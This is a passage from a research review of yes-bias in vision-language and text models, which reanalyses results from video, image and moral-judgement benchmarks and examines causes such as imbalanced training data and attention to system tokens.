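| Qwen2-VL 72B | 85.2% | 36.4% | 70–77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 80.4% | 53.6% | 59–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 66.2% | 50–63% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 72.3% | 41–59% |

Five of the seven models clearly lean towards "Yes", and the larger model in each open family leans less. Qwen2-VL 72B and the closed models answered only 150 items per test. GPT-4o could lean either way. In a control test, where the false caption came from a different clip, it accepted only 63% of the true captions and rejected the false caption in all of those pairs. This suggests its threshold for "Yes" was too strict, at least for easy items.

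The event-order test uses captions of the form "First, A. Then, B." and swaps the two events to make the false caption. People got every pair right. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.3% and LLaVA-OneVision-72B 46.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 2.7% and Qwen2-VL 7B 0.4%, far below chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash must have said "Yes" to both orders in at least 68% of pairs. It accepted 95.8% of true captions on average over the seven tests, so even if it accepted all of them in the other six, it accepted at least 71% in this one, yet it got only 2.7% of the pairs right.

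### Basic and misleading questions

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a basic question, whose answer is "yes", with a misleading one, whose answer is "no". The questions cover objects and their relations, the order of events, details, and two kinds of claim that go beyond what the video shows. The project page lists 1,800 questions on 948 videos, while *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) lists 976 pairs, or 1,952 questions, on the same number of videos.

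One question pair in *VideoHallucer* is about a clip on Waldorf salad. The basic question is whether, based on the video, we should dice the apples. The misleading question is whether we should chill the dish, and the official answer is "no" because the clip doesn't include that step. But chilling the salad is sensible advice, so some wrong "yes" answers may come from cooking knowledge or a loose reading of the word "should" in the question.

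The table combines results from the 2024 leaderboard with newer ones from Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*. The values of d′ and c follow from the two accuracies, with every wrong answer treated as the opposite answer:

| On VideoHallucer | Results from | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2024 | 90.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 2.50 | −0.03 |
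| GPT-4o | 2024 | 75.1% | 74.2% | 53.3% | 1.33 | −0.01 |
| PLLaVA-34B | 2024 | 90.8% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 1.35 | −0.65 |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 2024 | 95.1% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 0.82 | −1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2026 | 74.6% | 68.8% | 49.6% | 1.15 | −0.09 |
| VideoMind-7B | 2026 | 76.3% | 64.6% | 46.8% | 1.09 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2026 | 76.4% | 64.3% | 46.6% | 1.09 | −0.18 |
| Video-R1 | 2026 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% | 1.02 | −0.37 |
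| EVA | 2026 | 88.3% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 1.08 | −0.65 |

Video-LLaVA accepted more of the true statements than people did, but it also accepted four fifths of the false ones. GPT-4o and PLLaVA-34B are far apart on the leaderboard but distinguish true statements from false ones about equally well. PLLaVA-34B has the lower paired accuracy because it answers "yes" more readily.

The 2026 rows, which cover five open systems, show this even more clearly. Video-R1 is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, while VideoMind and EVA first look for the relevant part of the video and then answer. With about a thousand pairs, each d′ has a margin of roughly ±0.12, so the five are hard to tell apart in sensitivity. Their criteria range from almost neutral to a strong lean towards "yes", and paired accuracy falls steadily as the lean grows. Gong and colleagues note that EVA is good at locating moments in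 a video but does badly on the misleading questions, and they take this as a sign that skill at locating moments doesn't protect against hallucination. But EVA has the highest score of the five on the basic questions, so a lower threshold for "yes" would account for most of its errors on the misleading ones.

Some wrong answers are neither "yes" nor "no". On the 2024 leaderboard, VideoChat2 got 29.7% of the basic questions and 25.8% of the misleading ones right, and only about 26% of its answers were "yes". These figures are consistent only if about half of its replies to misleading questions were neither "yes" nor "no", so its similar scores on the two sets don't by themselves show that it has no lean. By the same calculation, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave such replies to about a tenth of the misleading questions, so its 42.3% accuracy on those questions somewhat overstates its lean.

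The kind of false statement also matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, report that before they applied their correction, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 73.9% of the misleading questions about order and 81.0% of those about details, but only 52.5% of those in the "factual" category, which includes the salad question. They report this model's results only for the misleading half of the questions, so its lean is unknown.

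### More frames, opposite leans

Longer input can push models towards either "yes" or "no". In *MESH*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about clips from television series, such as "Is a bottle present in this video?" For the false items about objects, they took objects from scenes in other kinds of room, so a restaurant scene might come with a question about a bed. The object questions include 14,663 with the answer "yes" and 13,975 with "no". Models also answered four-option versions, where guessing would score 25%.

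The paper reports accuracy and the True-rate, which together give the accuracy on each kind of question if all answers were valid:

| Model on MESH objects | Accuracy | True-rate | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Four-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NV-32B | 63.0% | 86.3% | 98% | 26% | 81.4% |
| Oryx-7B | 68.4% | 22.4% | 41% | 97% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 78.4% | 31.4% | 60% | 98% | 86.3% |
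| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.9% | 40.1% | 76% | 98% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 50.4% | 92% | 93% | 86.6% |

LLaVA-NV-32B answered "yes" for three quarters of the absent objects, but usually picked the right object from four options. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor yes/no score to a bias toward positive answers, and the four-option result supports this. Of the 16 models with usable figures on this test, only one other leans clearly towards "yes", while eight lean towards "no" by about eight points or more. Those eight include Qwen2-VL 72B, which leans towards "Yes" on VELOCITI. The false items probably explain part of the difference between the two tests, because a bed in a restaurant is much easier to reject than a man who really is in the clip. But they can't explain why Qwen2-VL missed 40% of the objects that were present.

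Yang and colleagues also tested some models with a single frame showing the object at its largest, instead of 32 frames. With one frame, LLaVA-NV-32B answered 85.7% of the yes/no questions correctly, so its True-rate was at most about 65%, assuming the same mix of labels. With 32 frames, its True-rate rose to 86.3%, while its four-option accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.6% to 81.4%. Oryx-7B had 83.6% accuracy with one frame, which puts its True-rate at 35% or higher. With 32 frames, its True-rate fell to 22.4%. The extra frames made both models lean much more strongly, LLaVA-NV-32B toward True and Oryx-7B toward False.

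MESH's action questions are closer to the false captions in VELOCITI, since some swap the actions of two people in the same clip. But 2,491 of the items are true and 15,089 are false, so always answering "no" would score 86%, and the results are informative only when split by type of item. Yang and colleagues report that InternVL2.5-78B did well on the false action questions and was less reliable on the true ones, the same lean as with objects.

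### False claims from a self-described expert

Unlike the tests described so far, *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) uses a speaker who claims to be a video expert, describes something that didn't happen, and asks whether it is true. This part of the REVEAL benchmark has 2,232 items about 186 first-person videos. The false claims reverse the order of events, replace an action with a similar one, reverse a change of state, or alter an object.

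People rejected 89.6% of a sample of 400 false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, GPT-5-nano 48.1%, Qwen3-VL-235B 41.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 29.9%. On reversed events alone, people rejected 96.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.4% and GPT-5-nano 43.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it also wrote the false claims, although the researchers ran a separate check with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the writer.

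REVEAL measures false alarms under social pressure, not a lean towards "True" in general. All its claims are false, so a model that always disagrees would get a perfect score. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that without matching true claims they cannot fully separate deference to the user from a general habit of agreeing. A second control would present the same false claims without the expert, to show how much the expert adds to the false-alarm rate.

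The same gap affects the comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. Qwen2-VL 7B rejected 37.8% of the claims before this training and 29.1% after. The training may have made the model more deferential, or just more likely to agree with any statement.

Another part of REVEAL suggests that models may accept a false order because they did not detect the true one. When asked to report what was wrong with an edited video, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial changes, such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of temporal changes, such as shuffled frames. People detected 93% of the spatial changes and 97% of the temporal ones.

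### Choosing an order, or declining to choose

Like Winoground in its original form, a forced choice between two event orders can't reveal a lean towards "True", though it can reveal a preference for options in a certain position.

Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, used models as judges of image sequences. They built one set of comparisons from 600 correctly ordered cooking sequences by swapping steps or inserting pictures from another recipe. Another set has 672 comparisons with sequences made by image generators. The judges were two open models with about 7 billion parameters and versions trained further for the task. They could choose the first sequence, the second or "unknown". Accuracy was close to 50%, with a bias of up to 15% towards the first option. These comparisons measure only how well the judges tell sequences apart and whether they favour one position,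 so they don't test for yes-bias.

Ianaro and colleagues also had models rate one sequence at a time from 1 to 5, which is closer to a True/False judgement. Models gave similarly high ratings to ordered and shuffled sequences, much as a model with a yes-bias accepts both statements in a pair, though Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 1 or a 2 in 91% of cases. Converting the ratings to True/False answers would also require choosing which ratings count as acceptance.

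Feng and colleagues also ask for the order of events, but let the model answer "unclear". Their EvOrderBench has 579 groups, each with one question about two actions and four selections of frames from the same video. In one group, the early frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and in the late frames the lamp is on and the notebook open. Two frames from the middle show that the notebook was opened first. Without them, the right answer is "unclear", but Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp was turned on first. The benchmark uses each selection twice, with the letters for the two actions swapped, to cancel any preference for a letter. This makes 4,632 questions in total.

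This test measures whether a model withholds an answer when it should. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B ordered the actions correctly in 81.3% of cases where the frames settled the order, but answered "unclear" in only 0.9% of cases where they didn't. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 88.6% and 32.9%. It answered "unclear" in 74.4% of cases where the frames showed neither action, but in only 6.5% where they showed exactly one. Feng and colleagues conclude that open models answer when the frames are relevant to the question, even if they don't settle it. A model that accepts a statement because it suits the picture makes a similar mistake, though EvOrderBench can't show that the two mistakes have the same cause.

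EvOrderBench is the only one of these tests with results for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. With reasoning switched on, they ordered the actions correctly in 96.8% and 97.7% of cases where the frames made the order clear, and declined to give an order in 91.3% and 96.9% of cases where the frames did not. If they accepted false statements about equally clear clips, it would probably not be because they couldn't see the order.

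It is still unclear whether they accept such statements, because none of these 2026 papers reports separate accuracies on true and false statements about video for a current leading model. The newest such figures come from Gong and colleagues and cover five open systems. The REVEAL result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, covers only false claims.

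## How can a lean towards "True" be told apart from other errors?

A "True" answer that is scored as wrong adds to the measured yes-bias, whatever its cause. The label may be wrong, or the model may favour a particular word or option position. The model may also have overlooked a "not", or answered from memory instead of from the image. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison in which they predict different answers.

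### Wrong labels

If an annotator overlooks a chair, a model that correctly answers "Yes" is marked as giving a false alarm. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels that POPE takes from MSCOCO. Two people reviewed all 500 photographs and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. They found that 9.3% of the "Yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "No" labels. The wrong "Yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. The wrong "No" labels involve things that are hard to spot, such as a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

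Because most of the errors are in the "Yes" labels, POPE tends to understate a lean towards "Yes". A model that sees no motorcycle and answers "No" gets a miss it doesn't deserve. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous items, which left a set where "Yes" is right for 43% of the questions. The table gives yes-bias in percentage points, worked out from their counts and averaged over POPE's three versions:

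| Model | Yes-bias, old labels | Yes-bias, new labels | F1 rank of 17, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | +4.0 | +7.4 | 1 → 10 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | +8.3 | +11.6 | 11 → 17 |
| Ovis2-4B | −4.0 | +1.0 | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | −6.3 | −0.7 | 12 → 2 |
| PaliGemma-3B | −9.8 | −3.8 | 17 → 14 |

The number of models that lean towards "Yes" rises from 5 of 17 with the old labels to 11 with the new ones. This change is easy to miss in the raw True-rates. For example, PaliGemma's True-rate only moves from 40.2% to 39.5%, but the neutral value drops from 50% to 43%.

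Wrong "No" labels are rarer, but they matter a lot for a model that makes few false alarms. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) examined 137 cases where PaliGemma answered "Yes" but the POPE label was "No". The object was present in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so almost half of these apparent false alarms may not have been errors.

POPE's negative questions have also become too easy, with many models scoring above 90%. Augustin and colleagues therefore searched a huge collection of web images for harder cases. They had a language model describe scenes that might make a vision-language model report a given object that isn't there. They also adjusted generated images until the model under attack answered "Yes" while an object detector did not find the object. They then used the descriptions and generated images to search for real images with the same effect. In the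 images they found, one model mistook baobab trees for a sausage, and another mistook beads for a leopard.

Their benchmark DASH-B has 1,341 such images for 70 objects, all of which had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object was absent. The benchmark adds an equal number of images that do contain the object, so accuracy and negative accuracy determine the other columns:

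| Model on DASH-B | Accuracy | Negative accuracy | Positive accuracy | True-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9% | 40.9% | 97% | 78% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 44.8% | 98% | 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 60.1% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.3% | 76.7% | 96% | 60% |

PaliGemma2-3B has a True-rate of 41% on POPE and 78% on DASH-B. Bad labels can't explain the 78%, since people checked the negatives. But the negatives were chosen because other models failed on them, and the positives were not chosen this way. DASH-B therefore shows that the false alarms are real, but not that a model would also say "Yes" too often on a fair mix of questions.

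The wording of the question also affects the answers. Augustin and colleagues found images for which PaliGemma answered "Yes" to "Can you see a ... in this image?" and then asked about the same objects in the same images in eleven other ways. It still said "Yes" 71.6% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time with a wording close to one from its training. Without the same comparison on images that contain the object, we can't say whether that wording made PaliGemma better at telling whether the object is there or just more inclined to say "No".

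### Word, position and verdict

A model could favour "yes" because of the word itself, because it usually comes first in instructions such as "Answer yes or no", or because it affirms whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these three causes for text-only judgements. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gave 1.35 million answers to questions about twenty moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much reasoning the models could do. The dilemmas have no official answers, so the study measures whether a model's answers to equivalent questions agree with each other.

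The first step crosses two questions, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", with two printed orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". A model with a settled view should switch words when the question is reversed. For each printed order, let d be the probability that the model endorses a course of action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" endorses it. A positive d is a pull towards "yes". Then

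word pull = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position pull = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

Swapping the order of the options separates a pull towards a position from a pull towards a word, because only the positional pull then favours the other word. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a d of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a pull towards the last option.

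The second step replaces the words with the letters A and B. Either letter can stand for the affirmative answer, either can come first, and the question can ask about approving or opposing, which makes eight forms. Averaging over them cancels any preference for a letter or a position, leaving only a preference for affirming the question, which the paper calls verdict attachment. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (+0.04), and GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the most (+0.42). The result held when digits and symbols were used as labels.

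Luna's word pull in the yes/no format was practically zero, though, which is puzzling because a preference for the affirmative verdict should also favour "yes". Either a pull towards the word "no" cancels the preference, or the preference appears only with neutral labels. The paper stresses that a test with only yes/no answers would have missed this preference, but that also means the preference would not have shown up as a yes-bias in such a test.

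A small pull can also mean that the questions were easy. The form of the question hardly affected a model's choice when the model clearly preferred one course of action, and the pull was strongest when it rated both about equally. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, but it rated the two courses about equally in only three of the dilemmas. An image test would also need statements that are hard for the model, or it could miss a lean.

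### The same design with images

A version for images could use the two sentences about Fred, one true and one false, and ask of each "Is this statement true?" and "Is this statement false?" Each explanation predicts its own row of answers:

| | True statement: "true?" | True statement: "false?" | False statement: "true?" | False statement: "false?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
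| Favours "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes every statement as true | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Overlooks the word "false" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Misreads the images | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An ordinary true/false test has only the first and third columns, where favouring "Yes" and taking every statement as true look the same. Reversing the printed order of the answers would isolate the effect of position, and using letters as the answers would separate a preference for the word "Yes" from a tendency to affirm.

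Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, come close to this design. They gave eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 670 questions about photographs, each asking whether two things have the same colour or material. They then asked whether the two things differ. A model that gives the same word both times contradicts itself. The last column follows from the other two:

| Model | Same word to both questions | Both answers right | Both wrong, but consistent |
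|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 91.6% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.7% | 76.7% | 17.6% |
| Average of all eight | 31.4% | 53.0% | 15.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 almost never changed its answer when the question was reversed, whereas Qwen3.5 nearly always did. But Qwen3.5 tends strongly to answer that things are different, whichever word expresses that. On the original questions, it was correct on 97.0% of the pairs that differ and only 25.6% of those that match. Its measured yes-bias would therefore be negative in a test that asked "same?" and positive in one that asked "different?". Five of the eight models lean towards "different" and three towards "same".

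Misperceiving the image explains only some of the errors. When Wu and Latecki asked about each object separately, the right answer followed from the two descriptions in 66.3% of the cases where the direct answer had been wrong. The order of the options also matters, since swapping them changed 11.8% of the direct answers in the six models they checked.

### Difficulty with negation

A drawback of reversed questions is that the model has to understand the reversal. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked opposite questions about visual illusions, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both in 46.8% of pairs. For example, it might answer "No" both when asked whether two things are the same and when asked whether they are different. The paper attributes this to poor understanding of the question, but a bias towards one word would also raise that figure.

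*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests negation with questions that have no "Yes" or "No" answer to favour. GPT-4o inserted a "not" into existing questions about images, as in "What is not parked in front of the garage?", with "motorcycle" and "car" as the options. There are 7,379 such questions, and 97 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand were correct. Twenty models scored an average of 29.7 points lower on these questions than on the originals. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100, and most of their errors came from questions that need specialist knowledge.

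A lean towards "Yes" can't cause this drop. Overlooking the "not" can, because the model then picks the option that answers the original question. If Qwen2-VL-72B did that on a share q of the questions and otherwise performed as before, its score would be

92.2% × (1 − q) + 7.8% × q

This equals 72.7% when q is about 23%. The same mechanism may explain why, in some model families, medium-sized models did worse than small ones. A model that recognises the parked car but misses the "not" will confidently choose the wrong option.

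In a true/false test, overlooking "not" also produces a different pattern of errors from a yes-bias. For the image of Fred driving, a model that overlooks "not" will answer "True" to "Fred is not driving", a false alarm, and "False" to "Fred is not asleep", a miss. If the test has equal numbers of true and false negated statements, the True-rate stays near 50% while accuracy falls well below 50%. The false statements in TempVS swap events and contain no "not", so overlooking "not" can't explain why models accept them.

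### Answers from prior knowledge

Models sometimes answer from what things usually look like rather than from what the image shows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering familiar images, adding a fifth leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and an extra row or column to chessboards. They used five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and all five answered every question about unaltered images correctly.

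One of the questions was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered such questions correctly 100% of the time on the original images, but only 25.1% of the time on altered images, where the correct answer is "No". This looks like an extreme yes-bias. In a balanced test, models with these scores would answer "True" 87% of the time.

However, Vo and colleagues also asked the models to count, and the same errors appeared even though these questions can't be answered "Yes". Counting accuracy on the altered images averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers matched the usual number. The models wrongly said "Yes" for almost the same share of altered images (74.9%). Reliance on the usual number is therefore enough to explain the wrong "Yes" answers, without an additional lean towards "Yes". The match is only approximate because the averages include some optical illusions and patterned grids.

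An object's background seems to prompt models to answer with the usual number. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, counting accuracy rose to 38.1%, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell to 35.1%.

Their yes/no question always named the usual number. Had they asked whether the five-legged puma has five legs, a model relying on prior knowledge that pumas have four would have answered "No", and its error would have looked like a lean towards "No". Qwen3-VL-32B made that kind of mistake when it rejected the true statement about star anise in a biryani. A fair test would therefore include true and false statements about both usual and unusual things. A model with a yes-bias would accept too many statements of every kind, while one that relies on prior knowledge would accept statements that match what is usual and reject those that don't.

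The optical illusions in the study show how overall accuracy can hide such an error. Half of the pictures were classic illusions, and the other half were altered so that the well-known answer was wrong. The models scored 23.7% on the altered pictures, which implies about 78% on the originals, so they mostly gave the well-known answer to both. Their overall score was 50.9%, about what guessing would produce.

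### Leans towards "No"

LLaVA-1.5 7B answers "Yes" to 95% of the questions on Winoground but to only 42.3% of those on MME, where "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions. Given its 79.0% accuracy on MME, it must have answered 71% of the positive questions and 87% of the negative ones correctly.

Chan and colleagues point out that MME often asks about the whole picture, such as whether it shows a certain landmark or type of artwork. A coarse impression is often enough to answer these questions, so the model should rarely need to default to "Yes". This could explain a small yes-bias, but not why the bias is negative. Perhaps the model says "No" when it doesn't recognise a landmark by name, though nobody has tested that here.

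Text-only models often lean towards "No". Before correcting for such leans in *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models on four balanced sets of yes/no questions and found a moderate lean towards "No" across all of them. Some individual results were much more lopsided. On a set of reading comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer, presumably "No", 91% of the time and was 59.0% accurate. The version trained to follow instructions gave its more frequent answer 63% of the time and was 86.6% accurate.

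Reversed questions show that some of these models do lean towards a particular answer word, whichever judgement it expresses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* asked text models whether an action was wise and, in other versions, whether it was unwise or a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" either way. They answered "Yes" to 15–20% of the "wise" questions and to 9–26% of the reversed ones, with one exception at 43%. Taken at face value, their answers make them look very cautious under the first wording and very willing to act under the reversed ones.

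The lean towards "No" can also depend on how the question is phrased. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* reports an average pull towards "no" of 0.11 on plain questions. On negative questions, the pull varied widely between models and languages, and sometimes became a pull towards "yes".

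## What makes models lean towards "True"?

Researchers have traced the bias toward "True" to training examples that are nearly always affirmative, to how models distribute attention over their input, and to training that rewards agreeable answers. More than one of these explanations can be right, since training also shapes how a model uses attention. But they lead to different predictions, which a few experiments have tested.

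### Training examples that mostly affirm

If nearly all the examples in instruction tuning mention things that are in the picture, a model can do well in training by always saying yes. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the instruction data of five early models, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and found no hard negative examples in any. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) also names an imbalance between positive and negative examples as a flaw of instruction data.

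That is only a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also changed the data. They had GPT-4 write 400,000 instructions from detailed image captions. About 180,000 of them are negative: they mention something absent, give a present object a wrong attribute, or alter a fact such as a name or a date. The researchers then trained a model on five mixtures and tested it with yes/no answers. The last column is the True-rate that these accuracies would give on a balanced test:

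| Training examples | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | True-rate if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive | 97% | 5% | 96% |
| Two positive per negative | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Equal numbers | 92% | 85% | 53.5% |
| Two negative per positive | 87% | 86% | 50.5% |
| Only negative | 10% | 98% | 6% |

This is the best evidence that training data can cause the lean. Training on negative examples alone produced an equally extreme lean towards "No", so the effect is not specific to "Yes". One weakness is that the test items come from the same collection as the training examples, so a model could partly learn how GPT-4 tends to word a false instruction. A text-only baseline would show how much that helps.

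The share of negative examples isn't all that matters. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *CIEM*, had ChatGPT turn captions into questions with the answer "yes" and similar ones with the answer "no", such as a question about a black cat when the caption mentions a grey one. They used 1.5 million of these to train two versions of InstructBLIP, built on different language models. The values of d′ and c follow from the two accuracies:

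| InstructBLIP version and extra training | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, none | 93.4% | 66.2% | 1.92 | −0.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's instruction data | 93.9% | 61.9% | 1.85 | −0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B, new questions, no explanations | 44.2% | 96.9% | 1.72 | +1.01 |
| Vicuna-7B, new questions with explanations | 87.9% | 84.7% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
| T5-XL, none | 93.3% | 53.7% | 1.59 | −0.70 |
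| T5-XL, LLaVA's instruction data | 93.8% | 52.2% | 1.59 | −0.74 |
| T5-XL, new questions, no explanations | 86.5% | 77.4% | 1.86 | −0.18 |
| T5-XL, new questions with explanations | 91.8% | 74.5% | 2.05 | −0.37 |

The training questions were probably close to balanced, since the same method produced 40,367 "yes" questions and 37,753 "no" questions for the test photographs. Yet when trained without explanations, the Vicuna version rejected more than half of the true statements, while the T5 version still leaned slightly towards "Yes". Explanations made a big difference to the Vicuna version. Because they come after the "yes" or "no", they can't help the model reason before it answers, so they must have changed what it learned.

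Both versions already leaned towards "Yes" before training on LLaVA's data, and the training barely changed them, so these results give little support to Hu and colleagues' view that current instruction tuning causes the problem. Their comparison of BLIP-2 with InstructBLIP is better evidence. InstructBLIP starts from BLIP-2 and adds instruction tuning, and the paper lists the same components for both. BLIP-2 got 65% of the "yes" questions and 85% of the "no" questions right, while InstructBLIP got 82% and 66%. Sensitivity is similar (1.45 and 1.32), but the criterion falls from +0.33 to −0.25. Instruction tuning seems to have turned a lean towards "No" into one towards "Yes", though the comparison can't show which part of the tuning did it.

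Models can also pick up an answer's frequency from the prompt, without any training. *BiasICL* (2025) put a fixed number of solved examples in the prompt and varied how many were positive. As the share of positive examples rose, models more often diagnosed skin cancer in photographs or a collapsed lung in X-rays, and the increase was mostly close to linear. Learning from a prompt may work differently from training, so this supports the training-data explanation only by analogy.

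The lean towards "True" varies between tests, which a fixed habit learned from the data would not explain. On POPE, the early open model mPLUG-Owl answered "Yes" to at least 96% of the questions. On MME, Liu and colleagues found that it correctly answered 62% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" and 55% of those whose answer was "No". This implies that it said "Yes" only about 54% of the time, if all its answers were valid.

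### Objects and pictures that models expect

Training data can also teach a model which objects tend to appear together. Li and colleagues found that the 30 most common of MSCOCO's 80 object types accounted for 67% to 75% of the objects that models invented in their descriptions. In pictures with a dining table, the 30 types that most often appear with one accounted for 83% to 91% of the invented objects.

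These figures link errors to frequency in MSCOCO, from which developers built much of the instruction data. They don't show that the instruction data caused the errors, because a language model can also learn from ordinary text that chairs stand around tables. Li and colleagues suggest a second possible cause, which is that language models wrote the instructions for LLaVA and several other models. The long descriptions in these instructions may mention things that aren't in the image, and a vision-language model that learns from such descriptions learns to affirm absent objects.

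Expected objects help explain which false items a model accepts on POPE, but not why models accept false statements in TempVS, where both events appear in the images.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) proposes that imbalanced training data causes another error. Models answered almost perfectly when a visual illusion was intact, but scored well below chance when someone had altered the picture to break the illusion. The paper argues that this suggests a bias in the data, because people can be fooled in both directions and the models err in only one. That is plausible, but the imbalance may be in the pictures rather than the answers. The models also preferred the matching option in multiple-choice questions, where they didn't have to say "yes". If training contains many intact illusions and few broken ones, a model could make this error without any general lean towards "True".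 The paper doesn't test its hypothesis by changing the data.

### Attention to the opening text

Chan and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. The input to LLaVA-1.5 starts with system tokens (a start marker and a standard opening message), followed by the image and the user's question. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. Earlier studies found that system tokens often receive more than 70% of the attention, although they carry little useful information.

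The researchers' hypothesis is that this leaves too little attention for the image and the question. To test it, they changed the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5 7B's language model, layers 25 to 32. They set attention to the system tokens to zero and divided it between image and text in proportion to what each already had. With α for the share of attention before the change and α′ for the share after it,

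α′(system) = 0

α′(image) = α(image) + α(system) × α(image) / [α(image) + α(text)]

The formula for text is the same, with image and text swapped. If the system tokens had 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the text 10%, the image would now get about 67% and the text about 33%.

The table shows the results before and after the change. The values of d′ and c follow from accuracy, True-rate and the share of "yes" items:

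| Test | True-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 45% → 33% | 84% → 88% | 79% → 85% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| HallusionBench | 90% → 60% | 46% → 53% | 10% → 19% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| NaturalBench, yes/no | 86% → 67% | 60% → 66% | 22% → 35% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 92% → 86% | 58% → 63% | 15% → 26% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
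| Winoground | 95% → 75% | 53% → 58% | 7% → 20% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| MME | 42% → 29% | 79% → 73% | – | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

(The paper gives MME a paired accuracy of 31% before the change, but its other figures imply at least 58% if they cover the same pairs.)

The change clearly reduced "Yes" answers, and accuracy rose on every test except MME. But c moved towards "False" on all six tests, while d′ stayed about the same or fell. One simple reading is that the model became less likely to answer "Yes" on all of them, whatever the correct answer. This helped where it had answered "Yes" too often and hurt on MME, where it had already answered "Yes" too rarely.

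On Winoground, the share of pairs with both answers correct rose by 12 percentage points but was still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The share with "No" to both captions rose by just as much, from 0.6% to 13%.

### More attention to the image, or to the question?

Many proposed corrections boost attention to the image, on the assumption that models give it too little. Chan and colleagues tested two of them. PAI strengthens image attention and contrasts the model's output with its output without the image. The other method doubles image attention in selected parts of the model. On Winoground, both left the True-rate at about 95%. On HallusionBench, the rate was 90% with PAI and 88% with doubling, compared with 60% when the attention was taken from the system tokens.

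They also moved all the attention from one part of the input to one other part. Accuracy on HallusionBench was 45.6% without any change, 58.0% after moving attention from system to text, 51.5% from system to image, and 47.2% from text to image. The researchers conclude that the model pays too little attention to the question as well as the image.

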